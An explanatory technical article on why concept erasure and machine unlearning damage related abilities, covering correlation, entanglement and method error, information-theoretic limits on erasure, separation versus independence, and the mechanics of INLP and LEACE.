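# When erasing a concept damages a related ability: separating model entanglement from real-world correlation

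## What is concept erasure, and why can it damage something else?

Concept erasure removes one kind of information, such as a person's gender, from the numbers that a machine-learning model computes about an input. Machine unlearning, a related technique, changes a trained model so that it loses some body of knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. Researchers use these techniques to make hiring software fairer or to keep dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, but they repeatedly find that abilities they didn't mean to remove also get worse.

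*LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced an erasure method of that name, reports a mild case of such damage. The researchers fed short biographies to BERT, an early language model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, and had a simple classifier guess each person's profession from the list. It was right 79.3% of the time. They then edited the numbers so that a classifier of the same simple kind could no longer detect gender in them, and accuracy on professions fell to 77.3%. The edit also made the profession classifier fairer. It reduced the difference between women and men in the chance of, for example, a surgeon being recognised as a surgeon. On a kind of average over all professions, that difference fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

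The damage was worse in the second case. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking from Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model. They tested it on four-option questions, where blind guessing earns 25%. Accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, as intended. But accuracy on introductory virology also fell, from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would score, and college biology slipped from 68.1% to 63.2%. The average on the general exam that contains both subjects fell by only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%, so it hid the loss in virology. Li and colleagues concede that their method "unlearns too much".

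### Editing what a model computes

A *representation* is the vector of internal activations that a model computes for an input. The representations in *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) contain 768 to 5,376 numbers. Information about gender or profession is spread across many of these numbers, not stored in any single one. The usual way to find it is with a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from representations alone. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If it can tell women's biographies from men's on biographies it wasn't trained on, the representations contain information about gender. If it fails, the information may still be there, because a more flexible classifier may still succeed.

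The *concept* is the labelled property that someone wants to remove, and the *task* is the ability or label that should survive. The same label can be either, depending on the goal. For example, gender is the concept for a company that screens résumés, but it might be the task for a historian sorting old letters.

An *eraser* is a function that takes a representation and returns an altered one from which the concept can no longer be read. In the résumé-screening example in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), the eraser receives only the representation, not the applicant's gender, so it also works when gender hasn't been recorded. An eraser that returned random numbers would hide gender perfectly, but it would also hide everything else about the applicant. Avitan and colleagues therefore give every eraser two scores: "leakage", which is how well a fresh probe can still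 predict the concept, and "surgicality", which is how well other probes can still predict a set of control concepts that should have survived. *Collateral damage* is a loss of this second kind, either on the task or on knowledge that the eraser should have kept.

### Changing what a model knows

An eraser edits a model's representations without changing the model itself, whereas *unlearning* changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. According to Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, the goal of unlearning is a model that no longer shows any of the knowledge in a chosen set of examples but performs as before on unrelated tasks.

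In practice, each demand has its own dataset. The forget set contains text about the knowledge to remove, and the retain set contains text about the knowledge to keep. For example, Li and colleagues used biology papers as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. Their method pushes the model's activations on forget text towards a random direction while keeping its activations on retain text close to their original values.

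A third collection, the adjacent set, covers the topics closest to the removed one that the model is meant to keep. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) splits English Wikipedia this way. The forget set was biology articles, about 3.7% of the text. The adjacent set was articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, and the retain set was everything else. The adjacent articles were used only to measure damage, and the damage to kept topics was greatest there.

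Making a model forget a text can reduce its accuracy on unrelated topics nearly as much as on related material. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made models forget small batches of Wikipedia passages, then tested one of them, Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy dropped by 9.3 points on the forgotten passages, 3.6 on other passages from the same topic, and 2.9 on unrelated topics. The test covered only that model and one rather harsh algorithm, gradient ascent, which in effect runs training backwards on the passages to be forgotten.

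### Five possible causes

Suppose, then, that a removal has cost some accuracy. Several quite different things could have happened.

The concept and the task may be correlated in the population where the model will be used. This is *real-world correlation*. People carry umbrellas when it rains, so a forecaster who must ignore umbrellas will forecast a little worse. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a medical example. Doctors often treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with a chest tube, so a tube on an X-ray is evidence for the diagnosis, and hiding it makes the diagnosis harder. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) isolates the effect using artificial data with three underlying factors, one of which was made to depend more and more on the concept. After erasure, the concept could be predicted no better than chance at every level of dependence.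 The two independent factors remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the dependent one became gradually harder to recover as its dependence on the concept grew.

A *dataset correlation* looks the same in the data as a real-world correlation, but it may not hold anywhere else. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties occur together almost exclusively in pictures of men. *ICON decomposition* (2026) summarises an experiment by Erogullari and colleagues, which found that the directions representing beards and neckties nearly coincide, and that pushing an image generator towards neckties also produced moustaches. An eraser that removed neckties along that direction would also remove much of the facial hair. We can't tell from CelebA whether the link holds among the people whose photographs the model will later process.

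The removed and retained knowledge may also have *shared content*, meaning facts or skills that belong to both or that let a person deduce one from the other. For example, anyone who can repair a lock knows most of what it takes to pick one. Unlike a correlation between labels, this overlap would remain even if no text ever mentioned the two subjects together. Barez and colleagues describe how a model that has lost a particular chemical synthesis may rebuild it by recombining harmless chemistry that it kept. A removal thorough enough to prevent this would have to remove some of the harmless chemistry as well.

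*Model entanglement* is overlap in how a particular model stores two things, beyond what their dependence in the data requires. Because of this overlap, erasing one can damage the other even when the two are unrelated. One suspected source is superposition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) explains that a model that linearly represents more concepts than it has dimensions must have some concepts share dimensions. Many writers use "entanglement" more loosely, for any shared structure, which makes examples hard to classify. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports that erasing "horse" from an image generator can visibly degrade its images of donkeys and zebras. Some of that damage surely comes from shared content, since the animals look alike and appear in the same fields. But the paper also finds that overlap in the part of the generator that draws the picture need not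 come from the part that reads the prompt, so the way this model stores the animal concepts probably matters too.

Finally, the damage may be a *method error*, meaning that a better method would avoid it on the same model and the same data. The LEACE researchers found an example when they erased parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT. An older method, INLP, removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information behind, while LEACE removed only 17. The harm to BERT's word prediction peaked at the sixth layer with INLP and at the eleventh with LEACE, so a researcher who had only INLP would have been wrong about where BERT relies on grammar. The choice of algorithm also makes a large difference in unlearning. When Su and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B, gradient ascent multiplied its perplexity on the forgotten passages (roughly, how badly it predicts them) by 12.85,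 while two gentler algorithms never multiplied it by more than 1.65. But the gentler algorithms also made the model forget far less, so this comparison does not prove that the extra harm was avoidable.

### Why the size of the loss does not reveal its cause

A little geometry makes the difficulty plain. Suppose a representation carries the task along one direction, a vector t of length 1, and the concept along another, c, also of length 1. The simplest eraser subtracts from every representation whatever part of it lies along c. Of the task direction this leaves

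t − (t·c)c, which has length √(1 − (t·c)²).

Here t·c measures the overlap of the two directions. If they are perpendicular, t·c is 0 and erasure leaves the task signal intact. If t·c is 0.6, erasure leaves 80% of the signal's length, and examples that were only slightly distinguishable from noise may no longer be. The loss depends on the size of the overlap, whether it arises because most nurses in the world are women, because most nurses in this sample are, or because training happened to put "nurse" and "woman" close together. A poor estimate of c can also add overlap.

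Overlap between features may not be a flaw. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) hypothesizes that features in language models often overlap because their meanings are related. If so, forcing them apart would distort the concepts themselves.

The profession classifier's loss of two points of accuracy could have several causes. Many professions employ far more women than men or the reverse, so erasing gender may have removed real evidence about profession. The collection of biographies may exaggerate that imbalance. A word like "actress" reveals both gender and job. BERT may also tie "nurse" to "woman" more tightly than the share of women among nurses warrants. Part of the loss occurred because the classifier had been fitted to the unedited representations. When the researchers refitted it on the edited ones, accuracy rose to 78.1%, recovering 0.8 of the 2 points.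 The refit also brought back much of the unfairness, with the gap between women and men rising to 0.158. The other 1.2 points could come from any of the other causes or a mixture of them.

The collapse in virology performance is no easier to interpret. Li and colleagues point to their retain set, which was too general to specify which biology the method should preserve, and they recommend a more specific one. If they are right, the collapse was a method error. But introductory virology is also more or less the first part of learning hazardous virology, and no choice of retain set changes that.

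### What depends on the cause

If the concept and the task are correlated in the world, a better eraser won't solve the problem, so we have to accept a loss or redefine the goal. He and colleagues redefine the goal. A hospital that releases X-ray representations for diagnosing pneumothorax cannot stop a recipient who knows the diagnosis from making a fair guess about whether the patient has a chest tube. Erasing all information about the tube therefore damages the diagnosis without concealing much. They instead require that the representation reveal nothing about the tube beyond what can be inferred from the diagnosis. Their eraser for this narrower goal recovers most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier lost under LEACE.

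If the correlation exists only in the dataset, the remedy is to use other data in which the concept and the ability don't occur together so consistently. If the concept and the ability share content, researchers have to decide what to forget and what to keep, and probably accept losing some of what they wanted to keep. Method error is the easiest to fix, because it only requires a different erasure method.

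Fixing entanglement in the model may require training a new one. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Wikipedia so that articles labelled as biology updated only a small reserved part of the network, which they then set to zero. This slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. A simpler alternative is to filter out the unwanted text before training, which they note leading developers increasingly do. Both approaches require retraining, which is a lot of unnecessary work if the damage came from an imprecise eraser. Conversely, a team that blames its eraser for damage caused by a real-world correlation can keep tuning it indefinitely.

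Much of the literature doesn't establish what causes the damage. Avitan and colleagues, who use profession and gender as their example, attribute the difficulty to "data correlation and *superposition*" and propose a better eraser, but their two scores measure the total damage without dividing it between those sources. Wybitul and colleagues raise a related problem in unlearning research. Earlier studies of entanglement kept the model fixed and varied the data or the algorithm, so they couldn't show how much of the harm came from the model. Measuring that requires changing the model while keeping the data and algorithm fixed.

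## How much must be lost when the concept and the task are truly correlated?

Real-world correlation is the only cause of damage for which we can calculate the minimum damage without looking inside a model. If the concept and the task are both yes-or-no, we only need to know how often they occur together. No possible eraser can do less damage than this minimum.

Suppose half of the X-rayed patients at a hospital have a chest tube, and 70% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 30% of those without one. The concept to remove, A, is the tube, and the task to preserve, W, is the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. The *base-rate gap* is the difference in how often the task label is positive with and without the concept, which here is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Assume also that the original representation, X, reveals both the tube and the diagnosis without error, so that if the erased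 representation, Z, fails to reveal the diagnosis, the erasure must be responsible.

### The cost in accuracy

Suppose the hospital requires *independence*, meaning that Z contains no information about the tube. A classifier that uses only Z must then diagnose a collapsed lung equally often in patients with and without tubes. If it diagnoses one in half of each group, it makes too few positive diagnoses among patients with tubes and too many among those without, and each missing or extra diagnosis is an error.

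In general, if a share p of a group has the condition and the classifier diagnoses it in a share s, the classifier must be wrong about at least |p − s| of the group. Let q be the true share in the other group. Independence forces the same s on both groups, so

sum of the two error rates ≥ |p − s| + |s − q| ≥ |p − q|.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this bound by essentially the same argument in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. In the hospital, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.4. Since the groups are the same size, at least 20% of all diagnoses will be wrong, whereas a classifier that uses X could get every one right.

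The proof holds for any classifier, so a larger network or more data wouldn't help. At least one group must have an error rate of half the gap or more, but the overall error rate can still be low when that group is small. If only 5% of patients had a tube, a classifier could diagnose everyone else perfectly. It would then misdiagnose 40% of the patients with tubes, but its overall error rate would be only 2%.

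The bound weakens gradually if the hospital accepts less than full independence. If the classifier's rates of positive diagnosis in the two groups differ by d, their error rates must add up to at least |p − q| − d. For the hospital, a difference of 0.1 would lower the minimum from 0.4 to 0.3.

This is a limit on the total error after erasure, not on how much error the erasure added. Zhao and Gordon's experiment used Adult, a dataset drawn from the 1994 US census, in which 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned more than $50,000. If a predictor of high income were perfectly independent of gender, its error rates for men and women would therefore add up to at least 0.197. But an ordinary neural network, with no erasure, had error rates adding up to 0.275, so the theorem alone doesn't prove that removing gender from this network had to increase its error.

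Removing it did increase the error. Zhao and Gordon trained the network against an adversary, a second network that tries to guess gender from the first one's internal activations, and varied the weight given to the adversary's success. With a weight of 5, the difference between men and women in the rate of positive predictions fell from 0.189 to 0.032, while the summed error rose only to 0.295. With a weight of 50, the difference fell only slightly further, to 0.028, but the summed error jumped to 0.360. The rising error is consistent with their theory, as Zhao and Gordon say, but the theory can't explain the size of the jump. Using the network trained with a weight of 5, but predicting a low income for a random eighth of the people regardless of its output, would also bring the difference down to 0.028, with a summed error of about 0.311. So roughly 0.05 of the error at a weight of 50 was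 avoidable.

### The cost in information

Accuracy is a coarse measure because it depends only on whether the best guess was right. Entropy, written H(W), measures uncertainty about the diagnosis in bits. Across the whole hospital the two answers are equally likely, so H(W) is 1 bit. Once we know whether a patient has a tube (A), the odds are 70 to 30 one way or the other, and the remaining uncertainty, H(W|A), is 0.88 bits. The difference, about 0.12 bits, is the mutual information I(W;A), the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis.

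To get a limit on erasure, we can count what Z reveals about the tube and the diagnosis together in two ways. We may start with the diagnosis and add whatever Z reveals about the tube once the diagnosis is known, or we may start with the tube:

I(Z;W) + I(Z;A|W) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;W|A).

Independence makes I(Z;A) zero. Rearranging gives

I(Z;W) = I(Z;W|A) − I(Z;A|W) ≤ H(W|A).

The inequality holds because Z can't remove more uncertainty about W than there is, and because the subtracted term is never negative. An erased representation therefore keeps at most H(W|A) bits about the task. If the original representation determined the task, and so carried all H(W) bits, erasure loses at least H(W) − H(W|A) = I(W;A) bits, which is the information the concept gives about the task.

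For the hospital this gives a minimum loss of about 0.12 bits out of 1, which sounds cheap. The true minimum is more than three times as large. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, worked out the best achievable value exactly for a yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no task, assuming as we did that the original representation determines both. It is

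H(W) − |p − q| · H(A).

In the hospital, H(A) is 1 bit because half of the patients have tubes, so the best eraser keeps 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 bits and loses 0.4. We can build such an eraser by hand. It replaces each X-ray with one of three outputs, which it hands out in these proportions:

| Output | Patients with a tube | Patients without a tube |
|---|---|---|
| "collapsed" | 30%, all with a collapsed lung | 30%, all with a collapsed lung |
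| "healthy" | 30%, all healthy | 30%, all healthy |
| "unclear" | 40%, all with a collapsed lung | 40%, all healthy |

Each output is equally common in both columns, so it gives no information about the tube. The doctor learns the diagnosis for certain for 60% of patients and has to guess for the other 40%, with a 50% chance of being right. On average, the output provides 0.6 bits of information about the diagnosis, and 20% of diagnoses are wrong. That is the minimum error rate under Zhao and Gordon's bound, so this example reaches both limits.

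The eraser's output provides the full 0.88 bits only to a doctor who already knows whether the patient has a tube. That doctor can read "unclear" as a collapsed lung if there is a tube and as a healthy one if there isn't. Anyone else loses 0.28 of the 0.88 bits. This loss is the subtracted term I(Z;A|W), the *conditional leakage*, which is the information about the concept that remains among inputs with the same task label. For example, among patients with collapsed lungs, only those with a tube are ever marked "unclear".

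The minimum loss in bits also depends on the size of the groups. If few patients had tubes, H(A) would be small, and so would the minimum loss. As with accuracy, the eraser can concentrate the damage on the smaller group.

Zhao and colleagues also considered the opposite priority, keeping all the information about the task and leaking as little as possible about the concept. The minimum leak is then I(W;A), or 0.12 bits in the hospital example, because anyone who knows the diagnosis can use it to guess about the tube. An eraser can also choose between the two methods at random for each patient. If it uses each half the time, it keeps 0.8 bits about the diagnosis and leaks 0.06 bits about the tube. Any eraser that does worse than such a mixture can provably be improved.

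When the concept and the task are numbers rather than yes-or-no labels, the limit depends on their correlation coefficient r. If Z doesn't help predict the concept's average value, it can explain at most a share 1 − r² of the task's variance. With a correlation of 0.4, Z therefore leaves at least 16% of the variance unexplained. Z can reach this limit when the features are Gaussian, but the limit may be too optimistic otherwise.

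### Preserving a representation for unknown tasks

All of this assumes that we know the task in advance. A company that sells representations to many customers doesn't know how customers will use them, so it may want to erase gender and keep as much of everything else as it can. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* addresses this case by replacing information about one task, I(Z;W), with information about the entire original representation, I(Z;X).

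If the erased representation Z is fully independent of the concept A, it can keep at most H(X|A) of the information in the original representation X, where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. The eraser's only input is X, so Z can't contain anything about A that X doesn't. Together with independence, this gives I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|A), which can't exceed H(X|A).

The paper makes two assumptions that affect how we read this limit. The first is that the representation X can take only finitely many values, which is reasonable for a fixed vocabulary of word vectors. If X could vary continuously, H(X|A) would be infinite and the limit would exclude nothing. The second is that no representation occurs in more than one of the concept's groups. The proof of the limit doesn't need this, but the paper's erasers do, because they use X to determine an input's group. When the groups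 are disjoint, X determines A, so H(X|A) equals H(X) − H(A). Perfect erasure then loses at least H(A) of the information in X, and H(A) is at most 1 bit for a concept with two values.

The *erasure funnel* extends this to imperfect erasure. It is a function, here called L(u), that gives the smallest possible leak about the concept for an eraser that keeps at least u bits about X. The paper takes bounds on it from earlier work on privacy:

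max{0, u − H(X|A)} ≤ L(u) ≤ u · I(A;X) / H(X).

Suppose the X-rays in our hospital contain only the tube and the diagnosis. Then H(X) is 1.88 bits and H(X|A) is 0.88. The lower bound permits an eraser to keep up to 0.88 bits without leaking anything. Each further bit it keeps must leak at least one bit about the tube, and an eraser that keeps all 1.88 bits leaks the whole bit about the tube. The upper bound guarantees that the best eraser never has to leak more than about 0.53 bits for each bit kept.

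On some datasets, an eraser can reach the limit exactly. The paper calls such an eraser a *perfect erasure function*. It exists when the representations in the two groups can be paired one-to-one so that both members of each pair are equally common in their groups. The eraser gives both members of a pair the same output, so the output reveals nothing about the group, but anyone who already knows the group can recover the original representation.

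The hospital meets this condition. Collapsed lungs are as common among patients with tubes as healthy lungs are among patients without them, at 70% each, so an eraser can give those two groups the same output. It gives the remaining two groups, at 30% each, the other output. This eraser hides the tube completely and keeps 0.88 bits about X, the most that any perfect eraser can keep. But it is useless for diagnosis, because half of the patients with each output have a collapsed lung. The three-output eraser from the table keeps the same 0.88 bits about X, but also keeps 0.6 bits about the lung. An eraser can therefore preserve as much of the representation as possible and still destroy the ability someone needs.

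If the groups' distributions don't match in this way, no deterministic eraser can reach the limit. The paper's method then picks a common output distribution and maps each group to it while scrambling the group as little as possible. On artificial three-dimensional data, the method reached the limit when the distributions matched. When they didn't, it still erased perfectly but kept less information.

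The researchers also removed gender from word vectors and religion from OpenAI's text embeddings. Their method leaked less about the erased concepts than earlier methods did, and it preserved about as much as the earlier nonlinear ones. On real data, the method has to estimate the distribution of high-dimensional vectors from a limited sample, so the guarantee of perfect erasure no longer strictly applies.

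### Independence or separation?

The losses so far all come from requiring the representation to be independent of the concept. He and colleagues used a weaker requirement for their X-rays, called *separation*. It requires that the representation contain no information about the concept beyond what the task label already provides.

In the hospital example, separation doesn't require losing any of the doctor's 1 bit of diagnostic information, whereas independence requires losing at least 0.4 bits for the same patients and representation. To achieve separation, the eraser can discard the X-ray and output the correct diagnosis. All patients with collapsed lungs then have the same output, so you can't tell from it which of them have a tube. The *permitted inference* remains: someone who sees a collapsed lung and guesses that the patient has a tube will be right 70% of the time, compared with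 50% for a blind guess.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) shows that this escape is general. If an eraser makes the two groups' representations identical within each task label, the lower bound on the summed error rates falls to zero. The classifier's positive prediction rates can still differ between the groups, but never by more than the base-rate gap. A zero lower bound doesn't guarantee good predictions, because erasure can't add information about the diagnosis that the original representation lacked.

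It would be convenient to have both, with no information about the tube overall and none within each diagnosis. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that this destroys the task completely whenever the base rates differ. The proof rests on an identity that splits the difference between the groups into parts. Choose any possible output of the eraser, and define four differences in how often it occurs:

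- D is the difference between the two groups overall.
- D₁ is the difference between the groups among people with a positive task label.
- D₀ is the difference between the groups among people with a negative one.
- S is the difference between positive and negative people within the second group, whose base rate is q.

Each group is a mixture of its positive and negative members. Writing out both mixtures and subtracting gives

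D = p·D₁ + (1 − p)·D₀ + (p − q)·S.

Independence requires D = 0, and separation requires D₁ = D₀ = 0. Substituting these values leaves (p − q)·S = 0, and since p and q differ, S must be zero. The output is therefore equally common among positive and negative people in the second group and, by separation, in the first. The same argument applies to every possible output, so the erased representation contains no information about the task.

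This also explains why the hospital's eraser couldn't reach the limit of 0.88 bits. A representation reaches H(W|A) only if its conditional leakage is zero, which means it satisfies separation. An eraser that already satisfied independence would then satisfy both conditions, and with yes-or-no labels and different base rates, it would keep no bits. In this setting, the 0.12-bit loss is therefore a lower bound that no eraser attains.

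### What partial erasure can keep

Real erasers miss both targets by some amount, so a theorem about exact erasure doesn't settle much by itself. Matsui Smola and Smola turn the identity into a limit on approximate erasers. Let ε measure how far the representation is from independence and ρ how far it is from separation. Then

signal ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p − q|.

In the general theorem these quantities are distances between probability distributions, but for a yes-or-no decision they are differences between rates. The signal is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate within a group, which is 1 for a perfect decision and 0 for a coin toss. The violation ε is the difference between the groups in how often the decision is positive, and ρ is the difference between the groups in true-positive rate or in false-positive rate, whichever is larger.

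The limit is a straight line, which is steeper when the base-rate gap is smaller. An eraser can stay on the line by satisfying separation and then withholding its output for a random share of people. In the hospital, releasing every diagnosis gives a signal of 1 with ε = 0.4 and ρ = 0. If the hospital replaces half of the outputs with a constant, ε falls to 0.2 and the signal to 0.5, and at least 25% of diagnoses will be wrong. If it withholds every diagnosis, the tube is fully hidden and the error rate is 50%.

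Under independence alone, the minimum was 20%, but the eraser that achieved it badly violated separation. If a doctor treats every "unclear" patient as having a collapsed lung, 57% of healthy patients without a tube get a false alarm, while none of those with a tube do.

Matsui Smola and Smola compared the line with three datasets. One was Adult again. COMPAS contains records of US criminal defendants, and the task there is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The last, ACS PUMS, contains survey data on income in California. For each dataset they computed the best available decision rule at every level of violation. The table shows the strongest signal that any threshold on their predicted scores achieved in each group, along with the difference in selection rates that separation forces on a rule with the weaker of the two signals. (That is the signal multiplied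 by the base-rate gap.)

| Data and groups | Base-rate gap | Best signal, harder group | Best signal, easier group | Forced difference in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | 0.199 | 0.633 | 0.730 | 0.126 |
| COMPAS, Black and white defendants | 0.132 | 0.306 | 0.369 | 0.040 |
| ACS PUMS, white and non-white respondents | 0.086 | 0.636 | 0.644 | 0.055 |

In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, the strongest signal compatible with exact separation equalled the best signal in the group that was harder to predict. So that group lost nothing, but the rule had to become less accurate for the other group until the two matched. The easier group lost very little of its signal on ACS PUMS, but about a tenth on Adult. This qualifies the hospital result, where separation required no loss of accuracy because the X-rays revealed every diagnosis perfectly in both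 groups.

The rules followed the line closely on the data used to fit them. On new data, the violations at this point were 1.09 times the minimum given by the line on Adult, 1.005 times on ACS PUMS and 1.87 times on COMPAS. The COMPAS figure isn't very informative, because that test was too weak to reject even a rule with more than twice the minimum violation. These rules set different thresholds for different groups, so applying them requires knowing each person's group. An eraser that receives only the representation may not be able to do as well.

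The same experiments included three established methods for learning fair representations. All their results fell below the line, most of them far below it. Matsui Smola and Smola point out that falling below the line proves nothing, because the limit follows from algebra and holds for any set of rows. The distance from the line, however, suggests that these methods violate the targets more than their signal requires, although part of that distance may exist because the data don't contain enough signal to reach the line.

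The comparison includes COMPAS because of a public dispute. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that the COMPAS risk score labelled Black defendants who didn't reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones, which is a failure of separation. The developer replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended equally often whatever their race. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan then proved that, when base rates differ, only a perfect predictor can be calibrated and have equal error rates. Anyone who picks separation as the target for an imperfect predictor therefore gives up calibration within each group. Matsui Smola and Smola derive the theorem using the same kind of averaging that they use for their result about erasure.

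It can also be hard to tell whether an eraser has reached its target. The theorem in the paper's title concerns audits that compare groups on a finite set of measurements. When the data can take infinitely many values, two groups can match on every measurement in any such set and still differ. In one experiment, the researchers matched the groups exactly on the averages of all input features, but a more flexible statistical test still detected a difference on all three datasets. LEACE enforces roughly this equality of averages, which guarantees linear guardedness (no linear predictor can predict the concept better than a constant guess) but not independence. The limits for independence therefore don't automatically apply to LEACE.

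### Where the theorems do not apply

If the concept and the task are statistically independent, the minimum loss is zero, because an eraser could output the task label alone and reveal nothing about the concept. So when erasing a concept damages a task that is independent of it, correlation can't be the explanation, and we should suspect the model or the method. A positive minimum means only that some damage was necessary. The Adult experiment shows how much damage an actual method can add beyond that minimum.

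The calculated minimum is also accurate only if the base rates are, and a correlation peculiar to the dataset would distort them. If the recorded labels are biased, part of the apparent loss may just be a reduced ability to reproduce that bias.

Separation is also limited because its meaning depends on the task. A representation that reveals nothing about the tube beyond what a diagnosis of a collapsed lung reveals may still reveal a lot beyond what another diagnosis does. Matsui Smola and Smola cite a result by Lechner and colleagues that no representation allowing accurate predictions is fair for every task, and they leave open which representation would be best for a family of tasks. The company with many unknown customers therefore cannot simply use separation to avoid the loss that independence causes.

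The largest omission in these theorems is shared content. They are about whether somebody can guess an input's label from a representation, while unlearning is about what a model can answer. Suppose that, in some exam, questions about viruses are exactly as likely as other questions to have "true" as the correct answer. The topic and the answer are then independent and the base-rate gap is zero, so the theorems permit an eraser that hides the topic without losing any accuracy. But a model that has really forgotten how viruses enter cells will unavoidably fail some ordinary questions about vaccines, because the answers depend on the same fact.

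## What does LEACE remove besides the concept?

An eraser fitted to data may cause more than the smallest possible loss. LEACE removes the difference between the groups' average representations. When the concept and the task are correlated, that difference contains some information about the task, so LEACE removes that information too.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a model turns each X-ray in our hospital into two numbers:

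x = y·(1, 0) + z·(0.6, 0.8).

Here y is +1 for a collapsed lung and −1 for a healthy one, and z is +1 for a patient with a chest tube and −1 for one without. Both directions have length 1, and their overlap is 0.6, so the concept direction points partly along the task direction. We first assume that tubes are equally common among patients with and without a collapsed lung, so correlation can't explain any loss.

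### Why repeated projection removes too much

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. INLP first trains a linear classifier to predict the concept. If w is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, INLP replaces every representation x with x − (w·x)w, which makes that classifier useless. It then trains a new classifier on the changed representations and repeats the process until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common label. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

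Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors to remove gender. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating stereotypically male words from stereotypically female ones fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, which they expected because INLP only protects against linear classifiers. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in such vectors.

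The hospital example suggests another reason INLP needs so many rounds. The best linear classifier for the tube uses only the second number, which is 0.8 with a tube and −0.8 without. INLP therefore deletes the second number and leaves y + 0.6z. This sum is still higher on average for patients with tubes, so a second classifier can partly predict the tube. The second round then deletes the only remaining dimension, which hides the diagnosis as well as the tube, even though the two were independent and both could be predicted from the original numbers without error.

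INLP fails here because the direction that best predicts a concept may not be the direction along which the groups' averages differ. The classifier's direction is (0, 1), which avoids interference from the diagnosis, but the averages differ along (0.6, 0.8). After INLP removes (0, 1), the averages still differ along (1, 0). Each extra round removes another whole dimension, along with anything else stored in it.

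*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed a single projection along the difference between the averages. It reported that this hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP scored better on WEAT, a test of stereotyped associations between words, but the researchers consider it unlikely that INLP removes subtler forms of bias.

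### What linear guardedness requires

The central theorem in *LEACE* explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same mean representation. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the concept and every coordinate, because

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(group j) · (mean of Xᵢ in group j − overall mean of Xᵢ).

In one half of the proof, all the groups have the same mean. A linear predictor's average output in a group equals its output at the group's mean, and the usual training losses are convex, so replacing every member of a group with the group's mean never raises the average loss. Because the means are equal, this replacement makes all the inputs identical, and no predictor can then do better than a constant guess. In the other half, the means differ, and a linear predictor can improve on the best constant guess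 by giving a little weight to the direction of the difference.

A two-valued concept has two class means, which differ along only one direction, so erasing it requires removing only one dimension. In the experiment on BERT, which used 18 parts of speech, INLP removed 18 dimensions in each of 20 rounds, or 360 in all, but 18 class means can differ along at most 17 directions.

### The LEACE formula

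Many erasers make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the representations least. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall mean. The matrix W "whitens" the data, which means that it rescales and rotates them until the coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. P then picks out the directions in which the whitened data covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result from x removes the concept.

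For a two-valued concept, the formula simplifies. Let δ be the difference between the two group means and Σ the covariance matrix of the representations. Then

r(x) = x − δ · [w·(x − μ)] / (w·δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ.

The vector w gives the weights of the best least-squares predictor of the concept. LEACE uses w to estimate how strongly the concept is present in x, but subtracts along δ. INLP uses its classifier's direction for both steps, and the single projection uses δ for both.

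Of all affine functions (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that achieve linear guardedness, LEACE changes the representations least, as measured by mean squared distance. This remains true if the distance weights some directions more heavily than others, because the problem splits into a separate regression for each coordinate, and the weights don't change the solution of any of them. An eraser that is also given each input's true label can make a smaller edit by subtracting the mean of the input's own group and adding back the overall mean.

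A "steering vector" is the difference between a model's mean activations with and without a behaviour. A popular way to suppress the behaviour in language and image generators is to subtract each activation's component along this vector. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues proved in *MidSteer* (2026) that this is equivalent to LEACE when the activations are already centred and whitened. For other activations, it isn't generally the smallest edit.

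In the example with independent tubes and diagnoses, the group means are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), and w points along (0, 1). The formula becomes r(x) = (x₁ − 0.75x₂, 0), which leaves the diagnosis signal intact. An orthogonal projection along the same δ would shorten that signal to 80% of its length.

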